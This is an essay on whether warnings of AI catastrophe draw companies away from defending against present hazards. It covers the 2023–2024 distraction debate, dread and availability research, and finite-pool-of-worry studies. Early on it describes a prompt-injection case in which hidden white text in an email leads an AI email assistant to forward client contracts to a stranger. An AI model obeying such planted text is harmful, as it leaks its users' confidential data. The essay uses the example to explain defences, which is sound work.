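# How catastrophic framings of AI risk affect which hazards organizations defend against

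## The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms

Catastrophic framing presents AI risk as vivid, large-scale disaster, from mass cyberattack to human extinction. In a well-known example from May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Organizations that use AI have more ordinary problems, such as tools that leak documents or that outsiders trick into doing things the organization never asked for. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws effort away from these present harms, while others expect a frightened organization to become more careful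 about AI in general.

### Prompt injection and data exposure

Two everyday AI hazards, meaning failures that already happen often when AI is used, dominate the discussion of corporate AI security. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that an AI system reads and follows as an instruction. For example, a manager might have an AI assistant that sorts her email and can open the company's shared drive. A stranger emails her a sales pitch with a hidden line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the newest client contracts and forward them to an outside address. The manager sees only the sales pitch, but the assistant also processes the hidden line and sends the contracts, so the stranger gets them without needing a password.

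Prompt injection exploits how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types database commands into a box on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever treating a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it takes in the developer's instructions and the stranger's text together and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this. He advises developers to limit the damage by giving an assistant that processes mail from strangers no more access to tools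 than a stranger would have, and by logging what it does. Measures like these are controls, a word that covers anything that prevents, detects or limits harm, including testing.

Data exposure occurs when confidential information reaches people or systems that should not have it through an AI tool. This can happen without an attacker. For example, an employee who pastes a few dozen client records into a free chatbot for a summary has given those records to an outside company. If the employer never approved the chatbot, this is also shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval or knowledge. A security team can hardly restrict or log a tool it doesn't know about. The manager's forwarded contracts are an instance of both hazards. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also describes other routes to data exposure. An assistant connected to internal documents can return more than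 it should, and an attacker can use prompt injection to extract protected material from it.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software weaknesses, released its third list for language-model applications in August 2026, with prompt injection first again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Sensitive information disclosure came second, according to SC Media (2026). Recorded incidents of prompt injection are fairly few, though, so its first place reflects professional judgement more than a tally of losses. The low count might mean that defences work or that victims don't notice. Either way, the harm from present hazards can also be uncertain, so the debate is not simply between speculative fears and fully counted harms.

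### Crowding out and spillover

Crowding out occurs when effort on one hazard reduces the effort spent on another. Suppose a company's directors read about an AI that could bring down a power grid and order the security team to spend the quarter planning for it. The team had planned to review what the email assistant can open, but postpones that review until next year.

Spillover is the rival hypothesis that concern or effort aimed at one hazard increases protection against another. For example, the directors of a second company read the same article and demand a list of every AI tool in the building. The list includes the free chatbot with the client records in it, so the company becomes safer even though nobody was looking for that problem.

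Both stories are easy to believe, and both could happen in the same company in the same month. It also matters whether worry, attention or actual defence is being crowded out or spilling over. Worry is how concerned a person feels. It has no obvious fixed total, because a person can start to fear a new thing without fearing the old things any less. Attention is what people talk about, search for and put on an agenda. It can have a fixed total, as in a two-hour meeting, where time spent on one hazard is not available for another. Actual defence is the set of controls that an organization has in place and working. It depends on money and staff, which can grow after a scare, and on whether a single control covers both hazards.

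What people worry about is a poor guide to what organizations defend against. A board can be alarmed about AI and discuss it at length without changing any settings on the company's email assistant. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments measure what people are concerned about after reading about AI catastrophe, while surveys of companies come closer to measuring what security teams fund and install.

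### The debate of 2023 and 2024

The distraction claim took its familiar form in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four criticized the letter in a statement, which Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses when the companies building AI were already concentrating power and widening inequality. The institute replied on a question-and-answer page that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation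 and damage to labour.

The extinction statement in May drew more of the same criticism. Melanie Mitchell (a Santa Fe Institute professor who did not co-author the 2021 paper) was still making the point in April 2024, when she told the newspaper *El País* that the dramatic idea of existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected her remark and others like it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis of the dispute. They also report that Gebru argued at a June 2023 conference that the people warning of an AI threat were the same people investing heavily in AI companies, and that the warning worked as a diversion.

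*Nature* made the claim in a 2023 editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI, which benefits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists control the discussion.

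As the UK's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, also warned against letting "proximate challenges" be "crowded out" by speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions, The New Daily reported in *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections* (2023). His example was AI-made content in the coming elections. Around the same time, he compared fears about AI to old moral panics over video games and bicycles and cautioned against premature regulation, according to Hogg (2023) in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. The claim therefore served both people who wanted tighter rules on AI companies and an executive who was wary of such rules. That is a reason to check the claim rather than trust whoever makes it, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

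Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues are among the few of these critics who explained how the distraction would work. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they argue that people and institutions have finite attention as well as finite money. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can study only so many dangers. People also take cues from one another about what to look at, so attention concentrates on a single topic. They conclude that making extinction a top global priority takes time and money from something else. They add that rules written for a future superintelligence may fit present problems badly. For example, limits on publishing AI models openly might make sense against a runaway system but get in the way of transparency. They concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public toward AI safety, though they worry that such an emotive issue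 could backfire.

The most common answer was that people can care about both present harms and catastrophic risks. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accused *Nature*'s editors of forgetting a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He saw no reason to choose between short-term and long-term risks, since good regulation has to deal with both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, went further, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

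An institution can use Price's rule to decide whether to take a risk seriously, but not to work out which other work will lose staff time as a result. Price himself grants that finite time and money force choices. Being sure that AI will or won't cause extinction therefore doesn't settle whether talk of catastrophe takes time and money from work on present harms. Even when a catastrophic risk is real, a vivid presentation of it can lead a company to buy the wrong protection. A scare about a catastrophe too remote for any company to plan for could still prompt one to make a useful inventory of its AI tools.

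Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI summit, and argues that the shift was welcome because resources are limited. This applies the finite-attention argument to government policy.

### The argument as Swoboda and colleagues rebuild it

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had made the distraction claim mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and set out to give it a form that someone could test. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter.) In their version, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

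- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing that the industry should regulate itself.
- AI corporations get to frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today. The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on whether its premises are true. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether, if so, it would distract anyone from present harms.

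They accept that investment soared. According to the AI Index Report, funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction drove the increase. In their view, the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made people more worried. In any case, extra investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones.

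Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in the debate about extinction risk, but point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement. They add that business leaders dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy too, where they usually played risks down, and argue that this influence comes from money and position. They grant that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but reply that companies lobby that way with or without talk of extinction. If anything, they argue, such lobbying strengthens the case for regulating companies now.

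The paper offers two counterexamples to the claim that corporations steer the conversation toward the future. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people in early 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the US securities regulator that the company's agreements with staff kept them from reporting safety risks, which looks more like an effort to suppress talk of harm in general than to redirect it. The authors concede that catastrophic framing could distract if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist and openly belittled current harms. But they doubt that a company would try this on purpose, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation.

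On legislation, the paper cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. It also cites the Biden administration's executive order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Politicians could in principle write rules that apply only to future capabilities, but in the paper's examples from 2023 and 2024 they mostly hadn't.

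Their answer to the second premise matters most for companies. Even if all four effects were real, distraction wouldn't follow, because attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". A danger as large as extinction has many possible causes, so thinking about it can lead people to examine other risks too. This is the spillover hypothesis, though they don't call it that. They nonetheless admit that some distraction is possible, both in principle and in practice. For example, someone worried about current harms might want developers to clean bias and toxic language out of training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider a waste of time.

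### What the reply leaves open

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald as evidence that present harms continued to receive attention. By their account, it found that after existential risk became a popular subject, policymakers continued to address current harms, Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or rose, and AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding. They also cite it as suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can increase attention to other risks. The Bletchley summit did emphasize existential risk, which they attribute to its being an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss.

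The search data are useful evidence against the crudest version of the claim, that talk of extinction crowds out every other AI concern. They are much weaker evidence against a subtler version, that interest in AI ethics would have been higher without such talk, even if it still rose. ChatGPT made nearly every AI topic more popular in 2023, so the rise in searches may mostly reflect its success. Swoboda and colleagues use the same reasoning to deny that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, but it applies equally to the search data.

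The larger gap in the evidence concerns companies. Legislation, searches and grants to non-profits don't show what a hospital or an insurer did about its AI tools. The two corporate examples involve firms that develop AI, and concern how those firms handled criticism. The Gemini case is also hard to apply to security, because Google acted on a failure that everyone could see and mock. A hidden line in an email may not embarrass anyone until the contracts surface somewhere, so concern for the brand, which the paper treats as a reason companies keep working on present harms, is probably a weaker motive there.

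The four effects also leave out the mechanism that Richards and colleagues had described, which is that an institution has finite attention. Hype, executive dominance, corporate framing and legislative focus all occur in politics and the press, and finite attention could cause distraction inside an institution even without them. The paper's only answer is that attention isn't always zero-sum. That is true, but attention can still be zero-sum quite often, for example in a security team whose headcount for the year is already settled.

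### From public policy to corporate security

Most of the original critics weren't thinking about security teams. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary from the research institute that Gebru founded, asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the same institute, gave Popular Science a list of concrete harms that included algorithmic harm, exploited labour and the climate impact of computing. Clegg was concerned about elections. The critics repeatedly mention bias, misinformation and labour, but not prompt injection. Richards and colleagues come closest to an exception, since they include cybersecurity and privacy among the concerns that a focus on extinction would lead people to neglect. The claim that catastrophic framing makes companies neglect prompt injection therefore goes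 beyond the critics' argument and needs its own evidence.

Security differs from the policy debate in several ways that don't all favour the same hypothesis, but two of them make spillover more likely in security. First, a biased hiring tool mainly harms applicants, whereas a company that leaks its own contracts suffers directly, so it has a reason to defend itself whatever the news is covering. Second, the same security control can more easily protect against both present and catastrophic hazards. Cleaning bias out of training data may do little against a rogue AI, but limiting an email assistant's access contains the damage whether the assistant is acting on a stranger's hidden text or has gone wrong by itself.

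In a company, however, far fewer people make this decision than in a country. A country has many legislators, agencies and charities, and some can work on deepfakes while others worry about extinction. In a company, much of the choice may fall to one chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the organization's security, and a small staff. If the directors want a briefing on AI catastrophe by Friday, the person who writes it may well be the one who would otherwise have checked the AI assistant's permissions.

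## Why some hazards frighten people more than their expected losses suggest

A hazard's expected loss is the chance that it happens multiplied by the harm it would cause. Directors who ranked their AI hazards by expected loss might well ask for a briefing on the email assistant's permissions before one on AI catastrophe. But few people rank hazards this way. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people actually judge hazards, and much of their work concerns dread, the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal.

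### How psychologists measured dread

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) introduced the standard method, the psychometric paradigm. They asked 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged how risky each item was, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, while others judged only the benefits. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

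Finally, the participants rated every item on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm comes
- how well the people exposed to the risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it in the gut
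- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These scales overlap a lot. For example, people tend to think that the victims of a new hazard understand it poorly, so anyone who knows one rating can guess the other. Factor analysis starts from a table of average ratings, with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale, and looks for a few underlying scores that could account for the overlap between columns. Each scale has a loading between −1 and 1 on each underlying score, which measures how closely the scale tracks that score. Two underlying scores were enough for the 1978 ratings. Later researchers called the first dread and the second unknown risk or unfamiliarity.

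Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans and again found two factors, which together accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales. The dread factor rose with gut-level dread (loading 0.90) and killing in large numbers (0.85), and fell with controllability (−0.88). The unfamiliarity factor mostly reflected how poorly the people exposed understood the risk (0.98) and how new it was. The ranking of hazards by perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years. Participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. They also dreaded nuclear power more, rating it an average of 5.3 on the seven-point scale for gut-level dread, compared with 2.6 for motor vehicles.

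Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* popularized the conclusion that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want it reduced and regulated. The 1978 data supported this. Dread correlated with perceived risk (0.64), and perceived risk correlated with the reduction people wanted (0.75 among those who rated benefits first and 0.66 among those who rated risks first). But when Fox-Glassman and Weber checked the link between perceived risk and wanted reduction, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but wanted almost no reduction. They scored police work at 54 and wanted it to be more than twelve times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the hazards had become safer since 1978, or that standards had shifted, but they can't fully explain the change. Dread therefore predicts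 how risky a hazard seems fairly well, but it predicts how much protection people will demand much less reliably.

In the 2013 ratings, perceived risk rose with dread but, unexpectedly, fell about as much with unfamiliarity. Some familiar hazards, such as smoking and handguns, are deadly, which helps to explain this. The hazards came from a 1978 list, so none was truly new by 2013, and the result may not carry over to AI.

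The dread factor may have separable parts. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, gut-level dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, but in two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. If the same is true of AI hazards, a person could find an AI disaster horrifying and still think someone can prevent it. A single dread score would hide that combination, which matters because a company has little reason to buy protection it expects to fail.

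### Availability, affect and probability neglect

The psychometric studies describe which hazards people fear, and other research tries to explain why their fear doesn't match the odds. One explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic in 1973.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), 111 students and 77 League of Women Voters members saw 106 pairs of causes of death and judged which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Participants usually got the order right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but most of the students chose tornadoes over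 asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people.

Lichtenstein and colleagues traced the errors partly to how much exposure each cause of death gets and how easy it is to remember or imagine. In a later experiment in the same series, they told participants about these biases and asked them to avoid them, but the participants couldn't. A short warning may therefore not fix a board's priorities. A director who has just read about an AI shutting down a power grid can easily recall that example, but probably can't recall one involving a hidden line in a sales email. Availability can also make people overrate less catastrophic hazards, so a director whose last employer leaked its client records may well overrate leaks.

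The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who likes a technology then tends to see it as both useful and safe, even though very useful technologies can be very dangerous. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found this pattern for AI. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (correlation −0.64). The link was weaker among experts (−0.30).

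These correlations don't prove that feelings are responsible, since some people might just keep their answers consistent. They do seem to arise within individual raters. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between risk and benefit scores taken from separate groups of people, although their list of hazards was also very different. To establish the cause, a researcher has to change what people believe about a technology's benefits and see whether their view of its risks changes too. Finucane and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2000, and Efendić and colleagues repeated and extended it in 2021.

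Affect can also make people in a company too relaxed about a hazard. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts gave AI that helps with their tasks a benefit score of 76 and a risk score of −35. The public was less enthusiastic but still rated its risk far below average. An AI email assistant is this kind of helper, and a manager who likes hers may find it hard to believe that it could send client contracts to a stranger.

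Availability distorts people's estimates of how likely a hazard is. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people also give those estimates little weight and react mainly to how bad the outcome would be. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. A director reacting this way might pay about as much to prevent a one-in-a-million disaster as a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

A clean test of probability neglect would describe the same frightening outcome to two groups, give them different odds, and compare what they would pay to avoid it. The German surveys offer only a hint of it. Across the 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no significant correlation between how likely a development seemed and how risky it seemed, either for the public (0.15) or for the experts (0.04). An earlier analysis of the public's answers, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*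 (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), found that perceived risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people rated the statements, and that perceived likelihood was not significantly related to those ratings. But participants were told to assume that each development comes true when rating its overall value, so they had no reason to consider its likelihood. Many may have read the risk question the same way, so the results would probably look much the same even without probability neglect.

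### Where AI hazards fall

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) measures perceptions of AI and ordinary cyber threats on the same scales. In April 2025, the researchers surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half in IT. The workers rated seven hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk, and then on nine scales much like those from 1978. The researchers averaged the ratings on these nine scales into scores for dread and unfamiliarity.

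| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Workers rated generative AI as by far the least familiar of the seven hazards, but ranked it only fourth for dread and second from last for overall risk. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to have made it frightening. Workers who dreaded AI more tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the hazards), but finding it less familiar had almost no correlation with rating it as riskier (−0.05).

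The description of generative AI probably lowered its risk score. Carbone and colleagues described it to the workers as a technology that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, and not as a tool for attackers. Their descriptions of malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft all mentioned criminals or damage. The three hazards whose descriptions mentioned neither got the three lowest risk scores. The table therefore doesn't show whether people fear an AI-enabled attack more than ordinary phishing.

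In the same survey, workers who felt more dread did not always report better security habits. Carbone and colleagues asked about habits such as checking where a link goes before clicking it, and sorted the workers into four groups by their dread and unfamiliarity scores. The group with the lowest dread reported much better habits than the "Concerned Bystanders", who had medium-to-high dread and a lot of uncertainty. Workers with fairly high dread and a good understanding of the threats also reported good habits. Workers who rated their own expertise higher tended to report better habits too.

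The workers reported their own behaviour, and one author works for the company that funded the study. The four groups were also poorly separated, with an average silhouette width of only 0.10 on a measure that can go up to 1. The survey covered what individual employees do, such as checking links, rather than which controls companies install. Still, it provides little evidence that frightened people are generally better protected.

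Brauner and colleagues asked about outright catastrophe, and respondents did not always rate the most extreme outcome as the riskiest. Scores in the table run from −100 to 100.

| Statement about AI in ten years | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse it | 68 | 78 | 68 | 91 |
| It knows everything about me | 61 | 74 | 44 | 35 |
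| Humans can no longer control it | 57 | 44 | 18 | −24 |
| It destroys humanity | 42 | 31 | −20 | −76 |

Both groups rated criminal misuse and loss of privacy as riskier than the destruction of humanity. Hardly anyone can think criminal misuse would be the worse outcome, so participants must have taken some account of likelihood, at least for the most extreme statement. The scores are rough, however. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, and the public gave the destruction of humanity a benefit score of −29 on a scale that went down to −100, which suggests that some people avoided the ends of the scale or weren't reading closely.

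These ratings come from people who read one-line statements in a questionnaire, without a vivid story about any of them. They show that people can worry about misuse and privacy without a catastrophe to prompt them, but not whether a frightening message about extinction would reduce that worry, as the idea of a finite pool of worry implies.

### Where prompt injection would probably fall

Neither the Italian survey nor the German one asked about prompt injection. In *AI-CyberDoSpeRT*, Bogodistov, Stafyeyeva and colleagues developed a survey of how aware managers, who are closer to corporate decisions, are of AI-related cyber risks. They use it to predict a firm's losses from cybercrime and how its managers prefer to handle risk, rather than to score hazards for dread and unfamiliarity. The placement that follows is therefore inferred from how people rate similar hazards.

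Prompt injection would probably score high on unfamiliarity because it's new, most people who use an AI assistant have never heard of it, and the victim, like the manager with the sales pitch, sees nothing unusual when it happens. Phishing is the nearest comparison for dread, since it also arrives by email and usually results in stolen data or money. The Italian workers gave phishing the second-lowest dread score of the seven hazards. Prompt injection would probably get a similar score, because it isn't usually fatal and tends to affect one organization at a time. It might score somewhat higher on lack of control, because a careful reader can spot many phishing emails but can't see white text on a white background.

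Prompt injection may be unfamiliar to most people and only moderately dreaded. In the 2013 ratings, hazards that were very unfamiliar but little dreaded seemed the least risky of all. If the same holds for AI, people will tend to underrate prompt injection even when nobody is talking about catastrophe, so a company could neglect it without having been distracted by such talk. One well-publicized attack that killed patients through an AI agent controlling hospital equipment, for example, would be easy to remember and could quickly make people dread prompt injection more.

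Data exposure is easier to classify because people already know what a leak is. When an employee pastes client records into a chatbot, the act is voluntary and familiar, much like sharing information on social media. The Italian workers rated social media sharing as fairly risky but not especially dreadful.

### Ranking two hazards by dread and by expected loss

In a made-up example, a company faces two AI hazards. An AI-driven attack that shuts the company down for months has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $500 million. A leak of client contracts through the email assistant has a 30% chance each year and would cost $4 million. Multiplying probability by cost gives an expected loss of $0.5 million a year for the attack and $1.2 million a year for the leak. If these odds hold for ten years, the company has about a 1% chance of suffering the shutdown and a 97% chance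 of at least one leak.

People dread the shutdown more than the leak because the shutdown is catastrophic and feels impossible to control, even though the leak's expected loss is 2.4 times as large. There are good reasons to take the shutdown more seriously than its expected loss suggests.

One reason is that a large enough loss can bankrupt a company. If the company can survive losses of up to $100 million, it could have a leak every year for a decade, lose $40 million in total and still be in business, but a single shutdown would bankrupt it. Expected loss averages over many possible futures, and a company that goes bankrupt in one of them can't make the money back in the others. Sensible households insure their homes against fire for the same reason, even though the premiums usually exceed the expected damage.

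The 0.1% is also much less certain than the 30%. Leaks happen often enough that a company can learn from its own records and those of similar firms, but nobody has a long record of AI-driven shutdowns. The shutdown has the larger expected loss if its true chance is above 0.24%, and an estimate for a new kind of attack could easily be off by that much. If the security team thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible, the average is 0.55%, which makes the expected loss $2.75 million, more than twice that of the leak. This argument should be used carefully, because the true chance could just as well be 0.01%, and anyone can make a disaster look urgent by picking a large enough number.

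More importantly, neither ranking shows where spending would reduce expected losses the most. Suppose the company has $200,000 to spend. Restricting what the email assistant can open might cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 10%, which would lower the expected loss by $800,000 a year. Spending the same amount on intelligence about AI-driven attacks might cut the chance of a shutdown from 0.1% to 0.09%. That would lower the expected loss by only $50,000 a year, so the company should restrict the assistant instead.

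Now suppose the organization has already restricted the assistant, and the 30% comes from employees who paste contracts into unapproved chatbots. Another $200,000 of training might only bring the chance down to 28%, reducing expected losses by $80,000 a year. Offline backups that cut the cost of a shutdown from $500 million to $100 million would reduce them by $400,000. The chance and cost of each hazard and both rankings are the same as before, but the money should now go to preparing for a shutdown.

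Executives rarely have figures this precise when they set a budget, but even rough estimates can help them find a control that helps with both hazards. If restricting the assistant also made it harder for an attacker to move through the company's systems, cutting the chance of a shutdown from 0.1% to 0.08%, the restriction would be worth another $100,000 a year. A team that assessed each hazard separately could easily miss that extra benefit.

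## Whether worry about one threat lowers worry about another

If a company's directors are already a little worried about its email assistant, reading about an AI shutting down a power grid could reduce that worry, increase it or leave it unchanged. Psychologists have debated how a new worry affects an existing one since the early 1990s, often using climate change as the existing worry, and political scientists have recently run similar tests with AI.

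### Three hypotheses

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, trace it to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber used the idea to explain why people worry less about climate change, which seems remote to most of them, than about everyday troubles such as money. If worry works this way, the directors' fear of a grid attack will make them less worried about the assistant.

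Early evidence that worry about one threat lowers worry about another was weak. In 2004 Hansen and colleagues showed some farmers a forecast of a very dry spring and others climate information from past seasons. Those who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty, but only 14 farmers took part. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis unfolded, but Ekinci and Van Lange note that shifting signals from politicians could explain that drop just as well.

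The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that people have a limited amount of attention. Directors who spend a week reading about grid attacks will read less about email assistants, but they may still report being as worried about the assistants as before.

Affect generalization is the hypothesis that worry about one threat can increase worry about others. In a 1983 study, Johnson and Tversky found that a heightened sense of risk from one threat could carry over to others. A director shaken by the grid article might become suspicious of every AI tool in the building.

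The finite pool of worry predicts that directors who are frightened of an AI catastrophe will worry less about the assistant, while affect generalization predicts that they will worry more. A finite pool of attention is compatible with either prediction, so a frightened board could worry more about the assistant and still never discuss it.

### COVID-19 as a sudden new threat

COVID-19 was an unusually good test because it suddenly frightened people all over the world who already had other worries. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic by surveying people and measuring how much Twitter users and the news media discussed each threat. As people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did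 not worry about it less.

The researchers had presented early results in a poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), which drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When someone became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to be more worried about climate change too. This fits affect generalization, but a common cause could produce the same pattern. For example, someone who loses a job may become more anxious about everything. Perceived similarity between the two threats explained only part of the link.

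According to the poster, when COVID-19 dominated Twitter and the news, people discussed climate change and terrorism less but the economy and unemployment more. The increase was presumably because the pandemic was closing businesses. A scare may therefore draw attention away from unrelated subjects and toward those people connect with it. Prompt injection could gain attention from a scare about an AI-driven grid attack if the directors see the two as part of the same problem, but lose attention if they think of it as ordinary IT trouble.

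Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was showed no significant change. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK, the two were almost level.

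Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020. People's stated views hardly changed over roughly the same period.

Climate protests and the Australian wildfires were in the news between the two surveys, and they might have hidden a drop in concern about climate change by raising it roughly as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because very few of their respondents had a family member in the protests, and people who had heard about these events did not change their views more than people who hadn't.

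Beiser-McGrath (2022), however, found a loss of concern in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, a study of whether economic hardship weakens support for climate action. Evensen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, also from UK panel data. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

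Studies of social media mostly support the idea that worry about one threat displaces worry about another. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) analysed nearly 19 million tweets that mentioned climate change. The number of these tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to their university's press release, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022). It fell even though Twitter gained users and there were more Atlantic hurricanes. When COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the finite pool of worry.

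*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

### Why surveys and tweets disagree

Much of the conflict arises because surveys measure stated concern, while tweet counts measure attention. Survey researchers ask people how serious climate change is, so even someone who hasn't thought about it for weeks will give an answer. People tweet about climate change only if they think of it unprompted and prefer it to other topics. Falling tweet counts are therefore good evidence for a finite pool of attention, but weak evidence that anyone has stopped worrying.

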